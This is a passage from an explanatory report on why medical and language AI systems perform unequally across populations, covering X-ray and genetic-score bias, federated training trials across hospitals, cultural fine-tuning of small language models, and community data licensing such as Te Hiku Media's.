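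General-purpose chatbots may have a similar gap. In a test included in the same 2025 review, GPT-4o was less accurate on melanoma in darker skin. The test used 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many images of each skin tone it used to train the model, so the test can't show whether a shortage of darker-skin images caused the gap.

### Chest X-rays: patients, machines and hospitals

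*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that models wrongly classified patients as healthy more often in some groups, including Black, Hispanic, female and young patients, and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

A shortage of data is a plausible explanation for some of these groups but not for women, who supply 41% to 48% of the images in the four American collections that Yang and colleagues used. Patients aged 18 to 40, by contrast, supply only 14% of the images from Boston.

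The gaps between groups may also arise partly because some patients' X-rays are harder to read, but that doesn't seem to explain all of them. If it did, radiologists should have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared radiologists with a model that learned from X-rays paired with text. Across five datasets, the model had consistently larger gaps than the radiologists did.

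How a technician takes an X-ray also matters. Patients who can stand usually have the machine behind them, but those too ill to stand are often X-rayed from the front with a portable machine, which makes the heart look larger. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* (2026) analysed 112,104 X-rays and found that common abnormalities, including an enlarged heart, appeared more often in images taken from the front. Some of that difference reflects real illness, since sicker patients are more likely to need a portable machine.

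If hospitals use portable X-ray machines more often for one racial group than for another, a model may pick up the difference in technique and appear to respond to race. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that reducing the influence of such technical factors also reduced underdiagnosis bias. Marey and colleagues attribute much of the difference in performance to technical factors and hospital sites. Some analyses have found that racial gaps largely disappear after accounting for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

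Models can also learn to recognize the hospital. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, an article on bias in medical AI, describes Covid-19 models that learned which institution had produced an image instead of features of the disease. Suppose one hospital treats mostly pneumonia patients and puts a distinctive metal marker on its X-rays. A model could score well by looking for the marker, then fail at a hospital that uses a different one, even if the patients there were identical to those in the training data.

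The review by Suleman and colleagues includes a model that looked for signs of multiple sclerosis in brain scans. Its AUC at outside hospitals was 0.836, and rose to 0.933 when its developers added computer-generated lesions to the training images. This suggests that developers can sometimes fix at least part of a model's failure at new hospitals without obtaining patient records from them.

More data from an under-served group can still help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that started with 512 X-rays from Black patients and 512 from White patients. The researchers used a small network to estimate how hard each group was to learn from, then used the estimates to choose the mix for a training set of 30,000 images. Compared with the original mix, this reduced the AUC gap between the groups for all nine findings,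 by 29% to 96.5%.

The gains were less consistent than those percentages suggest. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and did not fall for White patients. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the gap shrank although the AUC fell by 0.04 for both groups. For pneumonia, the gap shrank because the model got worse for White patients and stayed the same for Black patients.

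A newer and more accurate type of model benefited less. For four of the nine findings, the researchers' method left the original mix unchanged. Prioritizing one group raised the AUC for pneumonia in Black patients from 0.771 to 0.784 but slightly lowered it for collapsed lungs, from 0.744 to 0.737. An under-served group's data therefore seems worth collecting for some diseases and models, but a smaller gap is a poor measure of success unless somebody's care improves.

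### Genetic risk scores and ancestry

Genetic risk scores show more clearly why data from one population can't replace data from another. A score adds up the small effects of many variants, places where people's DNA differs. Most participants in the studies behind these scores have had European ancestry, and the scores generally predict disease less well in other populations, particularly people of African ancestry.

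One reason is that a variant in the score may only be a marker that tends to accompany the variant that affects the disease. The strength of their correlation depends on a population's history. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 in the population that supplied the data and 0.4 in another, and the harmful variant is equally common and equally harmful in both. The marker can predict a share of that variant's contribution equal to the square of the correlation, which is 81% in the first population and 16% in the second.

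More records from the first population would allow a more precise estimate of the marker's effect there, but the marker would remain a poor guide in the second. Researchers would need either data from the second population to find a better marker or enough biological evidence to identify the harmful variant itself. Differences in diet, environment and access to diagnosis also affect how well a score works, so ancestry doesn't explain every drop in accuracy.

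### When the records predict the wrong thing

Some American health systems used predicted spending to decide which patients needed extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that this method directed too little help to Black patients, who had historically received less care than they needed. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so a standard comparison of accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

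Suppose a health system spends $1,000 a year on each chronic condition a White patient has and $700 on each one a Black patient has. It offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $7,000. A White patient would qualify with seven conditions, but a Black patient would need ten. Adding a million more Black patients to the data would only make the model's estimate of the $700 more precise.

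The researchers who ran the X-ray experiment also used insurance records from a sample of 1,024 patients to test three prediction targets: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. They estimated how much data a model would need to learn about the Black and White patients it rated high-risk. If the two groups had similar needs, the estimates should have been close.

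The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the target was total costs, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when the target was chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore removed a difference that equal accuracy had hidden, although a smaller one remained among patients rated as low-risk.

A count of chronic conditions isn't a perfect measure of need either, because it includes only the conditions that doctors have diagnosed.

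### Fairness that doesn't travel

Developers can try to narrow the gaps between groups during training. Yang and colleagues tested how well this works by training 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the condition, the patient groups, the training method and its settings. Some methods gave more weight to smaller groups, while others tried to remove information about age, sex or race from the model's internal representation of an image.

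In the Boston data, the rate at which models missed an enlarged heart under ordinary training differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Several methods worked well, and the best closed that gap with little loss of overall accuracy. In some tasks, however, such as identifying healthy X-rays, when models became fairer by this measure, the reliability of their stated probabilities varied more between groups.

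Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from Stanford, Bethesda, Alicante and Hanoi. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. For 16 combinations of condition and patient characteristic, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' fairness in Boston and their fairness on the outside data. It ranged from −0.50 to 0.98, and was negative for five combinations and weakly positive for three more. In half the cases, choosing the fairest model in Boston would have been little help elsewhere, or even counterproductive.

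Another test ran in the opposite direction, with a model trained at Stanford and tested in Boston. At Stanford the model wrongly classified men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the model missed illness more often in women than in men, a gap that testing only at Stanford would not have revealed.

The best predictor of fairness at a new site was how little information a model's internal representation contained about a patient's group. Models selected this way had smaller fairness gaps at new sites, on average, than models selected for having the smallest gap at the original site. This method is useful when a developer has no data from the new site, but it may not suit every disease. Yang and colleagues note that sex is a direct cause of differences in breast cancer risk, so a model that ignored it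 could become less accurate.

The study is strong evidence that a fairness test at one hospital can't replace a test at another. Its evidence on race is weaker, because only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded it. Nobody could use these data to check whether a correction for racial bias in Boston would work in Spain or Vietnam, where the relevant groups might also differ. Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, doesn't require external validation of clinical AI. A hospital may therefore be the first to test an approved system on patients like its own.

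### Whether a transfer law has caused a gap

None of the clinical studies described here traces a gap in accuracy to a data-transfer law. Few fairness studies make the comparison that would reveal an effect of national borders. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Forty-seven grouped patients by race or ethnicity, seven by region or nationality, and only two by the location of the hospital.

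Some evidence fits poorly with a simple legal explanation. China tightly restricts exports of health data, yet more of the studies in the review by Chen and colleagues came from China than from any other country. Chinese developers can still use many of the country's health records, and the review didn't measure whether Chinese patients abroad were harmed.

In many poorer countries, the data that a law might withhold doesn't exist. Marey and colleagues report that in 2021 sub-Saharan Africa had 0.3 MRI scanners per million people and that 11 countries there had none. Specialists at their workshop listed five barriers to medical imaging AI: poor infrastructure, unrepresentative data, staff shortages, lack of money and uncertain regulation. The list is their judgement of what slows adoption and doesn't measure how any law affects a model's errors.

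To link a gap to a transfer law, researchers would need two versions of a model, one trained with the records the law had blocked and the other with the same number of records from elsewhere. They would test both on patients from the country whose records were blocked, using the same scanners and the same definition of the disease. This might become possible from 2029, when Europe's new health-data system opens many hospital records to developers, if the developers let outsiders test both versions.

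## Trials of local models, local data and federated training

A hospital that can't send its records abroad can sometimes let a model come to the records. Google researchers described the standard way of doing this, federated averaging, in 2016. Each round of training has four steps:

1. A central server sends every hospital a copy of the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients.
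3. The hospitals send back the changed parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does, and keep the records.
4. The server averages the parameters into a new model, which starts the next round.

The average is

w = sum over hospitals of (n_k/n) w_k,

where w_k stands for hospital k's parameters, n_k for its number of patients and n for the total. A hospital with 500 of 10,000 patients therefore has a weight of 5%.

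### Past the wall with the same imbalance

Federated training can get around legal barriers to sharing data and still keep the imbalance between groups. In the earlier dose example, group A supplied 95% of the records, and a model with one answer for everybody settled on 0.05, close to the right answer for A (0) and far from the right answer for B (1). If each group had its own hospital, A's copy of the model would learn 0, B's copy would learn 1, and the server would average them, weighted by number of records, to 0.05 again.

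Weighting the hospitals equally would only move error from B to A, as reweighting the records did. *Federated nnU-Net for privacy-preserving medical image segmentation* describes a breast MRI test in which an alternative to weighting by size did no better, probably because the centres differed little and the smallest had little to add. Local fine-tuning, in which a hospital trains the finished model further on its own patients, is more promising. In the example, 500 records would be more than enough to move B's copy from 0.05 to about 1.

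The example is harsh because the groups need different answers. When patients have more in common, a site can benefit from joining a federation even if it has little weight. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (2026) kept the total amount of data fixed and compared federations of equal sites with federations of one large site and several small ones. The unequal federations learned better, especially when data was scarce, perhaps because the large site's model gave the small sites a better starting point. But the experiment varied only the amount of data at each site and left differences between their patients for later work.

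### Six HIV sites in five countries

In *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested federated learning on the records of 22,234 people with HIV in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico. The models predicted, among other things, who would die within one or three years of starting treatment. The Haitian site had 13,456 patients (61% of the total), while the smaller of the two sites in Honduras had 283 (1.3%).

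| AUC across all sites | Death within 1 year | Death within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each site trains alone | 0.747 | 0.736 |
| Federated averaging | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| Federated averaging, then local fine-tuning | 0.758 | 0.742 |
| All records pooled | 0.762 | 0.743 |

For one-year deaths, federated averaging achieved about two-thirds of the gain from pooling data, but for three-year deaths it achieved no gain until each site fine-tuned the model.

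Haiti dominates these totals, and federated training made almost no difference there. Mexico and the two Honduran sites gained much more. Only 11 patients at one Honduran site and 13 at the other died within a year, and Jackson and colleagues trained on a third of the records, so each local model there had about four deaths to learn from. Almost any relevant data from elsewhere would help such a model. These small numbers also make the size of the gain uncertain, even though they repeated the experiment with 250 random splits of the data.

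Size only partly explained the gains, since one Honduran site gained far more than the other. Jackson and colleagues also divided Brazil's patients into artificial sites and made the sites increasingly different. Federated training got worse as the sites diverged, and when they differed most, a site did better training alone. Haiti may have gained little both because it had plenty of data and because its epidemic was unlike its neighbours'. A small population with ordinary needs may therefore gain more from a federation than one with unusual needs.

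The study didn't have to get past any legal wall. The researchers already had all the records in one dataset and simulated the separation.

### Small hospitals elsewhere

Other studies find that small hospitals gain most from federated training. In *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, models measured the angle at the base of the spine. At the two hospitals with the fewest images, the average error fell from 11.1° to 5.4° at one and from 16.5° to 6.9° at the other, while hospitals with more images gained much less. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* used records from 21 Brazilian hospitals, and the significant gains were mostly at those with fewer than 500 patients.

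A hospital may benefit from a shared model without helping to train it. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) trained a model at two institutions and tested it at a third. When the third had few records, that model generally did better than one trained there, though the advantage faded as local records accumulated. This is evidence that absence from the training data does not always mean worse service.

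*Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 160 articles, which found that federated models, trained without pooling records, were more accurate than local ones in 83% of comparisons. Where the local models weren't good enough for clinical use, the median gains ranged from 7.6 to 27 percentage points. Models trained on pooled records were usually better still, but where both methods were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was at most 1.5 points, a small loss for a hospital that can't legally pool its records.

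Most of this evidence comes from simulations. Only about 5% of federated studies in healthcare involve real deployment, according to *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026). One of the first large deployments, in 2022, connected 71 institutions to improve a public model that outlines brain tumours. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* reports a gain of about 25% on a measure of overlap with the true outline.

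Deployments that reach poorer countries have mostly tested the technical infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues installed their platform at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia and confirmed that its access controls worked. They measured accuracy separately, in a simulation with blood counts from 25 centres in INTERVAL, a study of English blood donors. Accuracy improved at all but one centre, but this does not establish whether a Gambian patient would benefit. Garcia-Dias and colleagues connected Britain and Thailand in a test that used synthetic chest X-rays.

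Fabila, Garrucho and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Federated learning in low-resource settings*, a study of tuberculosis diagnosis from chest X-rays in eight African countries. But the sites in Ghana and The Gambia used public datasets, so at most six countries contributed scans from their own hospitals.

Federated training also requires digital records and a connection that lasts through every round. Jackson and colleagues warn that their method takes many rounds, although the Brazilian Covid study found that performance levelled off after about five rounds. *Localized AI for stroke care in LMICs* points out that many district hospitals still keep records on paper, so the places that most need the method often can't take part.

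### Fine-tuning on a population's answers

Anyone with a suitable computer can fine-tune a language model whose parameters are public, without sending data to its developer. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* with Bielik, a Polish model, and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 3. They tested the models on one World Values Survey question, which asks respondents to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10.

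The researchers sorted American, Chinese and Slovak respondents into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model to answer as a member of each group. For each model, they then took the five groups whose answers it matched worst and trained it on those groups' answers to at least 200 questions about subjects other than religion. Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all American, and Qwen's were all Chinese. The table gives the average change in the distance between the model's answers and the respondents' answers, so a negative number is an improvement.

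| | Bielik, trained on American groups | Qwen, trained on Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Bielik's results improved for all five target groups. They got slightly worse on average for the other American groups, but improved for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups. One would expect the reverse if Bielik had learned how Americans think. More likely, as Czolgowski and Iyasele argue, the training pushed its answers up the scale for every group. That helped with Americans and Slovaks, whose average answers are 6.7 and 6.4, and hurt with Chinese respondents, whose average is 2.8.

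The 50% figure makes the result look worse than it is, because Bielik already matched the Chinese groups well before the training. On the 0-to-1 distance scale used earlier, the published averages imply a rise from 0.17 to about 0.25 for China and a fall from 0.29 to about 0.28 for the United States. After the training, Bielik matched the countries more equally but slightly less well on average.

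Qwen moved away from four of its five target groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model was too small to learn from the examples, or that its post-training had taught it to avoid answers that might seem dismissive of religion. They didn't test either explanation.

Each training example gave only the group's most common answer, so a model could not learn from them how much the group's members disagree. The test used a single question, so the results may not hold for opinions about divorce or democracy.

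### Local language without much local content

Spliethöver and colleagues tested whether ordinary training examples in a local language would help a model understand the local culture. The models had to judge whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognize a statement as a stereotype. The extra training covered tasks such as summarizing and rewriting, and included nothing specifically about stereotypes. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

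Most scores rose after training on examples in the test's language. Qwen went from 0.208 to 0.310 on the Dutch test, and Meta's Llama went from 0.359 to 0.404 on the Chinese test, though Mistral's model fell slightly on the Chinese test. More data did not always raise scores. Llama's Dutch score started at 0.371, fell to 0.355 after 10,000 examples, reached 0.391 after 200,000 and dropped back to 0.381 after 400,000.

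It isn't clear that the models learned anything about the Netherlands or China. Llama's score on the American test rose even more, from 0.272 to 0.401, after training on 200,000 extra examples in English, a language it already handled well. Spliethöver and colleagues suspect that the extra training partly undid earlier safety training that may have made the models too likely to label a statement a stereotype.

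The local data also relied heavily on foreign sources. GPT-4 had recreated one of the Dutch sets from an English original, and the Chinese set combined translated instructions with answers from ChatGPT. A developer could produce any amount of such text without consulting anyone Dutch or Chinese.

The content of training examples may matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment in which a model trained on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. This would help explain why training on Arabic alone might not give a model like AceGPT Arab values. New text isn't always necessary, since Sahu and colleagues raised some scores by using cultural markers with the same examples.

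### A Polish model against general ones

Bielik is an attempt to serve Polish speakers with a local model. SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source group, developed it using the architecture of a model from France's Mistral. Czolgowski and Iyasele, who work at an American university, compared it with Google's Gemma 3 and the small Qwen before any fine-tuning. In their comparison, lower numbers mean a closer match.

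| Distance from survey answers | Slovakia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (11 billion parameters) | 0.249 | 0.173 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0.306 | 0.199 | 0.293 |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | 0.286 | 0.436 | 0.348 |

Slovakia stands in for Poland, which is missing from this wave of the survey. Bielik came closer than Gemma to the survey answers in all three countries, and its lead was largest in Slovakia, which would fit a regional advantage. But Gemma gave an answer of about 7 for almost every group, so Bielik may just be better at adjusting its answers to a described person. Both models did best on China, probably because Chinese answers cluster at the bottom of the scale, which makes them easier to match. Qwen, a Chinese model, did worst on China.

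This is weak support for national models. The two rival models are small, and a single question about religion, put to a neighbouring population, is little evidence of how well Bielik would help a Polish pensioner with a tax form. The best commercial models have also nearly closed the gap between languages on translated exams, so a national model has to compete with models that are improving quickly.

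A government may still want a national model because a ministry can run one of Bielik's size on its own computers, where no foreign company can read the questions, change the model suddenly or withdraw it. That control could be worth some loss of accuracy, particularly for courts or the police.

### Inclusion and control

Supporters of inclusion argue that people missing from the data get worse service. The small hospitals' results support this argument, since a model trained on only four deaths predicts further deaths poorly. King-Okoye, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and reproducible AI*, call for continued efforts to recruit minorities into medical studies and biobanks so that AI works for them. If a community's leaders refuse to share its scans, the refusal harms patients whose tumours a better model might have found, and who may have had no part in the decision.

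The opposing argument is that data, once handed over, can be used for purposes its owners would reject. A company can sell a model back to the people who supplied the data, and a state can use better speech recognition to eavesdrop on them. Debates over localization laws concern what governments may do about this, but communities and hospitals often decide for themselves not to share data. *Multi-scenario evaluation of federated learning for privacy-preserving malaria prediction* (Kovor and Osei, 2026) reports that many health facilities in Ghana decline to transfer patient records even when the law allows it. King-Okoye and colleagues trace some minority patients' mistrust of medicine to historical atrocities and racism, and say these patients may be more afraid that an algorithm will reveal who they are.

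Both sides can be right about the same dataset. They disagree mainly about whether the people who supplied the data will benefit from it and whether they can stop uses they dislike. Removing what a model has learned from a file is much harder than deleting the file from an archive, so a community has most of its bargaining power before it agrees to share its data.

Federated training meets some of the objections. Kovor and Osei simulated a federation of five Ghanaian regions, using survey data on 10,287 young children, and performance fell by only about 2% when malaria rates differed tenfold between regions. But keeping records local doesn't guarantee control over their use. The parameters a hospital sends back can leak some information about its patients. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if a hospital's computer keeps training after a study's ethics approval expires, that use of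 the records is unauthorized even though none have left the building.

### Communities that set their own terms

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe its archived recordings of native speakers. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days. It used this speech to build a speech recognizer that was 86% accurate, and later raised the accuracy to 92%, or about one mistake in every 12 words.

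Te Hiku holds the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and does not regard itself as their owner. It decides who may use them and expects any use to benefit Māori. It declined to help an American data company that was paying for Māori recordings.

Te Hiku's work shows that a small population can get a working speech recognition system without handing its data to a large company. It may be hard to copy, because Te Hiku had an archive, engineers, public funding and an audience that trusted it, and many language communities have none of these. Accuracy in speech recognition also depends heavily on the test recordings, so Te Hiku's 92% can't be compared directly with a commercial system's score.

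A licence also covers only the copies that its holder controls. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognizer it released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of online audio labelled as Māori, more than four times as much as the competition collected. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but Te Hiku could not have withheld the correctly labelled audio, because other people had already put it online.

African researchers and lawyers designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License for African datasets. People in Africa and other developing countries can use the data on generous terms, while users in richer countries must agree to share benefits with the community that supplied it. An ordinary open licence gives a student in Enugu and a company in California the same rights, although the company is far better placed to profit from them.

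The African licence doesn't train a model, so it will have to be judged by the money, tools or further data that come back. It could fail if a company ignores the terms, because a community with little money would struggle to sue. It could also fail if the company decides to do without the data, which is a risk for any small language community that asks for payment.

### Having a say

Te Hiku's speakers supplied data to an organization from their own community, which chose what to build. Most people whose data is used have no such influence. The sites in the HIV study approved the use of 22,234 patients' records with a waiver of informed consent, which is common in research of this kind, and the researchers did not have to ask any of the patients which outcomes the models should predict.

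Having a say in a model's design means helping to choose the problem it addresses. The HIV models for Haiti and Honduras predicted death but could not predict cancer, because those sites didn't routinely collect cancer data. More records of the same kind would have improved the predictions of death, but they would not have given patients who were worried about cancer what they needed. Predicting cancer would have required someone to decide first that it was worth recording.

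The platform that Garcia-Dias and colleagues built has a mode in which each hospital tests a finished model on its own patients' data and reports the results. Hospitals in this mode send back no parameters, so they can discover that a model performs poorly on their patients but can't change it. Testing is still useful if a bad score leads the developer to fix the model or the hospital to reject it.

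Hospitals' say over how their data is used matters most when it includes the right to refuse. On this platform, each hospital's committee decides whether to join each project. During the trial run by Britain and Thailand, however, the software let administrators at the central hub record those approvals. A later version requires someone with permission from the hospital to record them. A promise that hospitals control their data can therefore depend on a software setting that few patients or doctors would ever see.

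King-Okoye and colleagues want communities to be partners from design to use. They describe communities where people discuss illness only within a trusted family circle. A prostate-cancer tool could be as accurate for men there as for other men and still do harm by sending results to a phone that the whole household shares. A few conversations with the community before launch would probably reveal this problem, which accuracy tests would miss.

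Partnership raises the question of who speaks for a community. A broadcaster, a hospital committee or a council of elders may hold views that many members don't share. A young Māori speaker might care more about having a phone that recognises her speech now than about a principle of guardianship, while someone older might remember why the principle seemed necessary. A licence that requires a developer to ask the community can't resolve these disagreements.
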